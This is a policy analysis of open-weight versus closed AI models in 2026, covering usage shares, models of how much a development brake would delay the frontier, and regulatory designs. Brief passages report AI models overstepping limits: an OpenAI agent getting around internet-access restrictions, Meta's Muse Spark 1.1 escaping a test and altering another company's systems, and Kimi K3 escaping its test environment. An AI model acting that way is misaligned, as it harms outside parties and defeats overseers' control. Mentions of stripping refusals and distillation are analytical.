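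Vercel, a US cloud company, runs a gateway that sends applications' requests to models from many developers. Changing models there takes one line of code, so any switching should show up quickly. Vercel reported that the open-weight share of all tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June (*Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026) and to 36% in July (*DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026).

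| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | |
| May | At least 17% | Under 4% | New V4 models from DeepSeek |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | Fable offline from 12 June, GLM-5.2 on the gateway from 16 June |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | Fable back on 1 July, Kimi K3 launched on 16 July |

Open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose in the month of the shutdown, but it was already rising fast. Plushcap's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* reports that DeepSeek's share grew from less than 1% in April to 17% in May. That gain of at least 16 points came before the order, while the total for all open-weight models rose by 18 points between April and June. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts the share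 at 28.4% on 24 June, twelve days into the shutdown, which is about the average for the month.

Constellation Research also reports that open models' share reached a record 62% on 22 August, more than seven weeks after Fable came back. Global Times reports that the share was down to 54% three days later, so a figure for one day can mislead. Still, the record came when no order was keeping a leading closed model offline.

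Price explains much of the growth. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token, and in July it processed more tokens than any other model. Google lost the most to DeepSeek, even though nobody had restricted its models. Google's share of tokens fell from 24% in June to under 11% in July.

New releases also matter. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 arrived on the gateway four days into the shutdown, at about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8, and its daily volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of June. Some of its users may well have wanted a replacement for Fable. But Kimi K3's daily volume tripled within weeks of its launch in July, when Fable was available again. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) finds that the use of open models also jumps with each launch on OpenRouter, a similar gateway. Another tally of OpenRouter's data, *OSS models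 decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), shows closed models leading 60 to 40 in March and open models leading by the same margin in mid-June, and most of that period came before the order.

Fable had little usage to lose. In its first four days it received 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. When Fable returned, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Many more teams will try a model in a month than in four days, so that figure would be possible even if every original team had come back, and it does not establish that any of them had moved elsewhere for good. Records of what the original teams used between 12 June and 1 July would be much better evidence of substitution than the monthly shares.

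Token counts also exaggerate how far customers have moved, because customers tend to use cheap models for high-volume work. In July, Anthropic still received 65% of spending on the gateway while handling 30% of the tokens. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* show that at least nine of the ten models used by the most teams between mid-August and mid-November were closed.

The next shutdown could have a larger effect than June's. Vercel describes GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of work from closed models, and the two models account for nearly all of July's increase in open-weight spending. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, similarly judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable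 work. A company that lost access to a closed coding model in December 2026 would have had better open alternatives than one that lost Fable in June.

### Which users a restriction delays

For safety, it matters who switches as well as how many. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. He models the wait for a substitute as random, so that the probability of having found one after t years is

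1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes. His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for the many small organisations that defend their own systems. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. A restriction therefore gives these attackers an advantage whenever their rate is higher than the defenders'.

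Commey's rates are assumptions, and he does not conclude that publishing is always better. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute, gain almost everything from an open release. But he counts a competitor's published model as one route to a substitute. If a restriction exempts open developers, it may delay all attackers only until one of those developers publishes a model that is good enough.

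### Developers who publish to escape a duty

A developer has reason to publish its weights to escape a duty only if the duty depends on whether the weights are public and complying would cost more than the developer would lose by publishing. Few current rules meet the first condition. The US state laws apply whether or not the weights are public, and the August testing framework is voluntary. The EU does exempt open models, but the exemption saves a developer only some documentation. China's proposed export controls would instead favour closed models.

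A laboratory can lose a lot of money by publishing a model's weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that laboratories earn back their training costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up. He was complaining that government delays shorten this period, and a 30-day review would indeed be expensive if the period is so short. But publishing the weights would let other hosts sell the same model from the first day, which would usually cost a leading laboratory more than waiting a month.

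Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, work out when an exemption would change a developer's mind. In their model, one company builds a general model and decides how open to make it, and another adapts it for a particular use. If the first company would otherwise stay fully closed, it opens the model just enough to qualify for the exemption when

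p > θ × (R + O − B − H)

Here p is what the duties cost a closed developer, and θ is how open the law requires a model to be, from 0 to 1. For a fully open developer, R is the revenue given up, O is the cost of documenting and releasing the model openly, B is the benefit to the developer's reputation, and H is the hosting cost saved.

Suppose R is 0.5, O is 1, B is 0.15 and H is 0.01, and the law sets θ at 0.5. The company will open the model if the duties cost it more than 0.67. For a model that performs five times as well, all four terms are about five times as large, so the threshold rises to about 3.35. If the duties cost 1, the developer of the weaker model would therefore publish it, while the developer of the stronger model would keep it closed and pay. If this is right, an exemption mostly adds open models that are behind the frontier, and a stricter definition of openness would have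 no effect without heavier duties.

If a law banned the sale of closed models but exempted open ones, the exemption would be much more tempting than the EU's exemption from documentation duties. A company would have no revenue from the closed model to give up, so publishing it would only have to be better than leaving it unused. Publishing might bring customers to the company's paid hosting or stop a rival from taking over the market.

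Meta is the most informative case because it has both published and withheld its leading models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, note that Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Its later plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 is consistent with trying to avoid review under the August framework, but also with Meta's practice of publishing weights, which began years before the framework.

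A company that published model weights to avoid regulation would have good reason to keep that motive quiet, so the lack of public statements proves little. Companies give commercial reasons for publishing. In July a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source groups published a letter, hosted by Microsoft (2026), arguing that open weights expand access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. The signatories treated regulation as a threat to open models and did not present it as a reason to publish them.

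Xu and colleagues show that such commercial reasons can lead a developer to publish everything even without an exemption. In their economic model, openness makes it cheaper for a customer to build on a developer's AI model, but some of what the developer discloses also makes it easier to adapt a rival's model later. A developer that expects to lose the customer anyway publishes everything and charges a high fee before the customer leaves. One that hopes to keep the customer withholds some information. If a law required full openness, this second developer might give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee, which could leave customers worse off for a time. The customer's experience with one model also makes switching harder, so some users of a restricted closed model would stay and wait.

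### How far behind open models are

If closed developers stopped, open ones would first have to catch up. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has grown slightly from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months and 7 points.

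The gap may be larger for the capabilities that worry governments most. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

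All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A gap measured at four months would then be nearly eight. However, badly configured hosts may make open models look worse than they are in some private tests, which would exaggerate the gap.

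Matching an old closed model is different from reaching the current frontier. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored as well as GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 already scored 60 on the same index, against GLM-5.2's 51. For a brake, the relevant lag is the time open developers would need to reach Fable 5. Lambert (2026) adds in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the open models have matched.

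### What open developers released during the 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

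Developers released open models throughout the summer and autumn. Tunguz lists three from one week in July, before the pauses: Inkling from the US company Thinking Machines, Kimi K3, and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in October, the month OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

The pauses do not explain these models. Training takes months, so a developer that published during a two-week pause had done most of the work before it began. The pauses were also shorter than the lowest estimate of the lag, and each stopped only some of one company's work. Closed developers also released new models in the same period, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch's October figure for cyber tasks does not indicate that open developers had caught up.

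### How much delay a longer brake would buy

As a simple model of a longer brake, suppose it stops every closed developer for D months and leaves every open developer free. If we measure capability in months of progress at the usual pace and set the closed frontier at 0 when the brake begins, the best open model starts at −g, where g is its lag. Without the brake, the closed frontier would have reached D by the end of the D months.

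If open developers progress at s times the usual pace, they end the brake at sD − g. The frontier is whichever is higher, this or the closed models still waiting at 0. Compared with where it would have been, the frontier therefore ends the brake

D − max(0, sD − g)

months behind. With a brake of 12 months and a lag of 4, open developers who keep up the usual pace reach 8, so the brake has delayed the frontier by only 4 months. At half the pace they reach 2, and the delay is 10 months.

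| Length of brake | Lag 4 months, usual pace | Lag 4 months, half pace | Lag 7 months, usual pace | Lag 7 months, half pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 10 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 4 months | 16 months | 7 months | 19 months |

A brake shorter than open models' lag delays the frontier by the brake's full length, because open developers don't have time to catch up. If they keep up their usual pace, a longer brake delays the frontier only by the length of the lag, so a two-year brake would cause no more delay than a one-year brake. If they slow to a fraction s of that pace, they close a lag of g months in g/s months. At half the pace, a 4-month lag takes 8 months to close, and each further month of the brake adds half a month of delay.

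A constant s is probably unrealistic, because open developers learn a good deal from closed ones. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is learning what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. When the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, which corresponds to an average s of 0.5.

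In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, the time to draw level is

T = g × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Once it has drawn level, it has nobody left to copy and continues on its own research alone. Applied to open developers with a lag of 4 months and a brake of 12, this gives:

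| Share of open progress that comes from diffusion | Time to draw level | Pace afterwards | Delay at the end of the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 months | 1.0 | 4.0 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 0.5 | 8.8 months |
| 80% | 8.0 months | 0.2 | 11.2 months |
| 90% | 10.2 months | 0.1 | 11.8 months |

In Gan's calibration, the share is about 81%. If it were the same for open developers, a one-year brake on closed models would have almost its full effect even if open models were exempt. But nobody has measured this share. Gan derives it from an assumed lag and catch-up time, which he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

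The delay may also shrink after the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing during a pause, so a paused laboratory can make up some of the lost time. It cites the AI Futures Project's warning that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends.

### What sets the pace of open developers

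**Compute.** Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a developer with a quarter of the compute would work at half the pace. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That is less than its six-month lag because compute keeps growing and better models speed up research, and it corresponds to an s of almost 1.4.

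Chinese open developers probably have much less compute than the leading US laboratories, and the November rule on chips rented abroad could reduce it further. Meta and Nvidia do not face this shortage, so s would be higher if they published their strongest models. A brake could also raise s if it left closed developers needing fewer chips and data-centre owners rented the spare ones to open developers.

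Customers who left restricted closed models would bring open developers more revenue, although other hosts can sell the same models and keep part of that revenue. Moonshot's share of spending on Vercel's gateway quadrupled in July, but only to 2.3%.

Open developers can also distill stronger closed models by training on their outputs. Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. Anthropic had separately accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

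Fable was available for about 19 days before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so distillation from Fable might have improved the last stages of K3's training but can hardly account for the whole model. Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models for much longer.

A halt in training would leave existing closed models online, and open developers could keep learning from them until they caught up. An order blocking access to a model, like the one in June, would prevent this for that model unless someone found a way around it. So a ban on access might slow open developers more than a ban on training, but it would also give users a stronger reason to switch to open models.

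A closed developer that slowed down instead of stopping might keep its lead. In Gan's calibration, it could cut the share of its compute used for capability research from 50% to about 0.9% and still not fall behind, because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full pace. The 13% figure is very low, and open developers with as many chips as Meta would surely exceed it.

### Whether open models discourage frontier investment

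Dean Ball argues that open models slow progress at the frontier even without rules meant to slow it. In July he called them "inherently decelerationist", according to cloudmagazin (2026). He accepts that they spread existing capabilities about as fast as closed models do, but he worries that if a free model soon matches every leading one, investors will have less reason to spend billions on training the next. Ball works for a company that sells closed models, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

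In an earlier discussion published by Interconnects AI, he guessed that government pressure on AI companies would be "probably profoundly good for open weight AI" in the long run. If he is right on both points, slowing closed developers would strengthen the open-weight competitors that make it harder to pay for frontier training.

Stout replies that cheap substitutes do not necessarily deter investment. Linux, a free operating system, does many of the same things as Windows, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it as investment moved to other products. He also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. Free models pose little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and customers who switch have decided that the best models are not worth the extra price.

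The figures so far support Stout's view. In July, Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as those of all other laboratories on Vercel's gateway, yet customers spent more on them than on everyone else's combined. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with its earlier projection. There is no sign yet that open competition has deterred investors, though spending might have grown faster without it.

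Yet Stout's second point does not address how frontier models are funded. Customers may be right to prefer a cheap model that is good enough, and the market may be working well, but if they choose that model, there is less money for the next frontier model. The comparison with Linux is also imperfect, because thousands of contributors can improve an operating system bit by bit, while a frontier model needs one very expensive training run.

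A brake that exempted open developers would strengthen Ball's argument. Closed developers normally stay ahead by releasing a better model before open ones catch up. If they had to stop, free models would match theirs after some months, and closed developers would have to lower their prices just when they needed money for the next training run. They would therefore have a financial reason to oppose such a brake even if it delayed the frontier for as long as it was in force.

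## Whether open developers can be bound equally

A government can bind open and closed developers equally while the weights are private. Once a developer publishes them, the government can still act against companies that host the model, but not against everyone who has a copy. It also has little direct power over developers abroad, which matters because most of the leading open models come from China.

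A brake could take four forms, which differ in when they apply and to whom:

| Design | Does it bind open and closed developers alike? | Who would enforce it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training runs | Yes, because nobody has published anything yet | The developer's own government, using data-centre records | Models that already exist, and developers abroad |
| A test or licence before release | Yes, if publishing the weights counts as a release | A regulator that can delay the release | Uploads from abroad, and every copy made after publication |
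| Duties after release | Only in wording | Regulators and courts | Private copies |
| Controls on hosts and cloud providers | Yes, for models that run on their servers | The government of the host's country | Private hardware and foreign hosts |

### Limits on training runs

A government could cap the size of training runs or require permission for large ones. Large runs need thousands of chips, so the government could check a developer's reported compute against the data centre's records. The EU already makes developers estimate their compute before the main run, but to restrict training it would also have to make them wait for approval before starting.

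A uniform cap can still favour open developers if they start from behind. Suppose every country capped training at 10^26 FLOP, and some closed laboratories had already reached that level. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 36 trillion tokens, it used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and could use about four and a half times as much before reaching the cap. If it tripled its compute every year, it would reach the cap in a little over 16 months. Until then, it would be catching up with the closed laboratories at the cap, which could not increase their training compute.

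A limit on growth would avoid this. If no developer could increase its largest training run by more than 50% a year, and all of them grew at that rate, a laboratory with a quarter of the leader's compute would still have a quarter of it a year later. But smaller developers would object that the law was protecting the leaders.

Since better methods can replace compute, a policy to slow AI development could also target research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments prepare thresholds for automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work such as making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This could work for both open and closed developers, but a regulator would have to see inside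 the company. The proposal also includes faster work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other could check compliance.

None of these limits affects models that are already public. Removing a model's refusals takes so little compute that it would stay below any practical cap.

A cap also does not bind a laboratory in a country that has not adopted it, although export controls can slow that laboratory down. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious candidate, because a laboratory cannot download them. Unpublished weights are another, since US export rules exempt only what is already public.

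### A test or licence before release

A requirement to test a model slows its release only if the results can delay or prevent that release. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* describes a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The same tests could apply to open and closed models, but the developer of an open model would have to pause before uploading the weights.

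The law would need to treat publishing a model's weights as a separate release from offering it through an API. A regulator that tested Large 4 only during Mistral's API preview might have approved it partly because of safeguards on Mistral's servers. Anyone who later downloaded the weights could run the model without those safeguards.

Testers would also have to find out what the model can do without its refusals. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, research director at the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The anecdote does not show whether the answer would have worked. A proper test would need to establish that and compare the answer with what people can already find elsewhere.

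The same standard would be harder for open developers to meet. If a closed model gives dangerous answers, its developer can add a filter on its servers and have the model tested again. An open developer would have to remove the dangerous capability from the weights or keep the weights private.

A regulator could enforce a licence against domestic developers, but Moonshot does not need American permission to upload a model from China. MacCarthy proposes allowing models into the American market only if they comply with US safety rules, whether they are open or closed, foreign or domestic. A closed foreign developer that refused would have to stop serving American customers. For an open model, the government would probably have to act against American hosts instead.

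### Free speech and licences for weights

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights could violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that restricted his posting of encryption programs online. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because training produces them and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. The government would also argue that it was regulating what the weights can do rather than any idea in them.

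If weights count as speech, a duty to get permission before publishing them would be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court review the decision promptly. A licence for weights could follow the same pattern, for example by giving a regulator 30 days to test a model and requiring a court order to block it for longer.

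This objection helps open developers more than closed ones, because a company that only sells access to its model does not publish weights. A court could therefore strike down a licence requirement for publishing weights but uphold one for selling access to the same model. A limit on training would be easier to defend because it does not single out publication.

### Duties after release

Duties like the EU's to monitor use, report incidents or recall a model have little effect on copies of an open model that run outside the developer's own API and the hosts it licenses.

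Liability is more promising because a court can hold a developer responsible for deciding to publish, without requiring it to control the copies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports keeping existing liability alongside new AI legislation, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He would divide responsibility by fault and would not shield a company from liability merely because it followed the legislation.

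If someone removed an open model's refusals and used it to attack a hospital, most of the fault would lie with the attacker, but a court might assign some to a developer that had published the weights without testing for such misuse. That risk could make developers more careful. But liability works only if someone can trace the harm to a particular model and the developer has assets within the court's reach.

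### Hosts, cloud providers and what a ban would involve

Governments could restrict a model that a foreign developer has already published by regulating the companies that host it. MacCarthy argues that people would have to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could cover all of these companies.

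This is largely true for the biggest models, which few people can run at home. But a criminal group could afford the hardware or rent it abroad, and smaller models run on ordinary computers.

Cloud companies that offer Kimi K3 by name can remove it from their lists, but they would find it harder to stop customers from running it on rented machines. Customers install their own software on these machines, and the companies do not normally inspect what they run. A customer could rename the file or fine-tune the model slightly, so that a simple comparison with the banned file would miss it. To find such copies, the companies would have to inspect private data, which many lawful customers would resent.

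Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it relies on). The answers depend on what the ban forbids:

| Forbidden act | Who would have to comply | What the ban would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Domestic developers | Foreign models and existing copies |
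| Hosting a model | Repositories and cloud companies | Private hardware and foreign hosts |
| Using a model in business | Companies in that country | Criminals and foreign governments |
| Possessing a copy | Everyone in that country | Few copies in law, but many in practice |

A ban on possession would cover the most people, but the authorities would have to search private disks to enforce it. It would also criminalise researchers and companies that downloaded the model when it was legal.

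A hosting ban is more practical, but it would also affect people in other countries. If the US government made Hugging Face remove a model, people in Brazil or India could no longer download it from the site either. Businesses that chose an open model to avoid depending on a foreign supplier could keep their copies but would still depend on American companies for further downloads.

### The case for equal treatment

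MacCarthy mainly argues that a dangerous model poses risks in ordinary use whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during cybersecurity testing because Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured the test. The model then altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt version 1.2 from the same testing just because Meta plans to publish its weights. He adds that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

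These examples best support rules that apply during development and testing. A model can attack another company before its developer releases it, so a duty to isolate models during tests makes as much sense for Meta as for OpenAI.

MacCarthy addresses the objection that safeguards on an open model are pointless after release because users can remove them. He replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its answers. The comparison is weak because a closed developer can watch for both and cut the customer off. A better reply is that a test can show whether a model is safe to publish at all, even if users could remove every safeguard afterward.

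MacCarthy would ban only dangerous models that had failed their assessment, and he thinks the assessments would have no force without such a ban.

### The case against it

Opponents of equal rules point out that a ban would come too late for copies already online. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers but not bad actors abroad, who would download the weights anyway. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers find substitutes sooner than small defenders do, which supports the same concern.

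MacCarthy answers that governments also outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, even though some people break those laws. A ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary users. That could reduce common kinds of misuse, such as fraud by people with little technical skill. But copyright is a discouraging precedent, because files are easy to copy and pirated ones remain available. One capable group that keeps a copy may be enough to cause the worst harms.

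Foreign developers might also gain. If only American companies needed a licence to publish weights, customers who wanted an open model could choose one from Moonshot or Mistral. A hosting rule that covered models from every country would remove this advantage on American servers, but not elsewhere.

### The case for stricter treatment

Some reasons for exempting open models can also justify stricter rules for them. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei writes that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because safeguards are hard to add, use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

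A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a probability q that a model turns out to be dangerous, and that it then causes harm h in each month that attackers can use it. If a closed developer withdraws the model after m months, the expected harm is q × h × m. The harm from an open model continues for T months, until defences have improved enough or attackers could have got an equally useful tool elsewhere. To keep the expected harm the same, the highest acceptable probability for the open model is

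q(open) = q(closed) × m / T

If m is one month, T is twelve months and the law tolerates a 6% chance of danger for a closed model, the limit for an open one is 0.5%. An equal limit on harm would then require the open developer to be much more certain that its model is safe. (The calculation leaves out the benefits of publication, such as cheaper tools for defenders.)

The usual reply is that only the risk beyond existing tools should count, which reduces T in the formula. If another developer will publish an equally capable model in four months, T is at most 4 and the limit rises to 1.5%. If such a model is already online, one more adds very little risk, and there is no reason to treat it more strictly. Anthropic used similar reasoning to defend Fable in June.

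The reply is persuasive for a single release, but less so for a long series. If each new model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available, a regulator might dismiss every increase as too small to matter. After ten releases, attackers would have a model 63% more useful than the best one available before the first release. The regulator could avoid this by measuring added risk against the tools available on a fixed date, but it would then have to justify blocking a model only slightly better than one anyone can download.

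The right value of T also depends on the kind of risk. Amodei worries that capable models could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Companies can often fix a software vulnerability much faster. Stricter treatment therefore seems easier to justify for biological risks than for every capability.

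### Amodei's own position on open weights

Amodei wrote the July statement after some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed the industry letter defending these models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

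Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that stopping US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not address his main fear, which is that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than the US has and use it for military or repressive purposes. The most dangerous such model might be kept secret. He also thinks such a ban would do little to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

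He instead supports three measures:

- **Chip controls.** The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling and other ways around the controls.
- **Action against distillation.** Governments should deter companies from copying closed models' capabilities on an industrial scale, whether or not they publish the result.
- **Mandatory tests before release.** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

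Amodei's position comes closest to equal treatment on testing. He wants to use tests to determine whether open models are riskier, and he thinks recent research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training could make them safer. For example, if dangerous knowledge were in a separate part of the model, a developer might be able to leave that part out of the published file. But he does not specify in this statement what should happen to a model that fails the tests.

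Anthropic has a clear commercial interest here. Action against distillation would protect its models from imitation, and strict tests might delay open competitors. But the same tests would apply to Anthropic's own models, and a ban on open-weight models would have helped the company more directly.

Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

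### What the pacing proposals say about open and Chinese developers

On 28 July, one day after Amodei's comments on open weights, employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories do not call for a slowdown now.

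The open letter from frontier lab employees, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, mentions neither open weights nor China. The signatories say that companies and countries face competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort. In its endorsement, OpenAI does mention open developers, saying it hopes to develop tools for this effort with other laboratories and "the open-source community".

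The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the letter came only days after the same laboratories championed openness. A company can publish weights today and still want a way to slow everyone down later. The signatories include the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines, both of which publish weights. But the letter leaves open how a slowdown would apply to models that anyone can download and keep improving.

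In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, proposing to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting training. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its own employees, so the evaluators could check the training process as well as the finished model. Frontier companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

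As worded, these steps depend on where a company is based and whether it is at the frontier, so publishing its weights would not exempt it. Meta could admit evaluators as easily as OpenAI could, because the evaluators would do most of their work before any release. But an open developer several months behind might not count as a frontier company, and if it continued at full speed, it could catch up with the companies that had slowed down.

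Chinese developers would come under Amodei's plan only at its last step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories can keep advancing. The last step would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a duty to test powerful models before release. A later agreement might limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. The testing agreement would matter most for open weights, because it could require Moonshot to test its next model before publishing it.

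In the meantime, Amodei wants to slow Chinese laboratories with chip controls and penalties for distillation. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. In the delay model, these measures would slow open developers in China, so slowing closed American companies would have more effect.

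Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that this lead also limits how much democratic countries can slow down. mtslive's *America First* questions the need to wait for China, arguing that only the United States can produce a frontier model. Mowshowitz also sees a larger lead than Amodei does, and he particularly doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. If they are right, an American slowdown could work for some time without binding Chinese open developers. But those developers might still reach the level at which the Americans had stopped, and they could then publish the weights.

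*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turns the plan into five principles for legislation, covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

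According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. California could then cover open models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, even if Congress did not. Mowshowitz also reports that embedded evaluators have not received the full access the laboratories promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Open developers could have the same concern about their data and training methods.

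### The US–China talks so far

The United States and China planned to hold talks in mid-September on the safety risks of frontier AI, according to the Reuters report in The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September and could have raised the subject then. In his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China and encourage further cooperation.

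A hotline can help once something has gone wrong. If a private copy of Kimi K3 attacked an American hospital, US officials could ask their Chinese counterparts what Moonshot knew about the model. But a hotline does not limit what either country trains or require Moonshot to test a model before publishing it.

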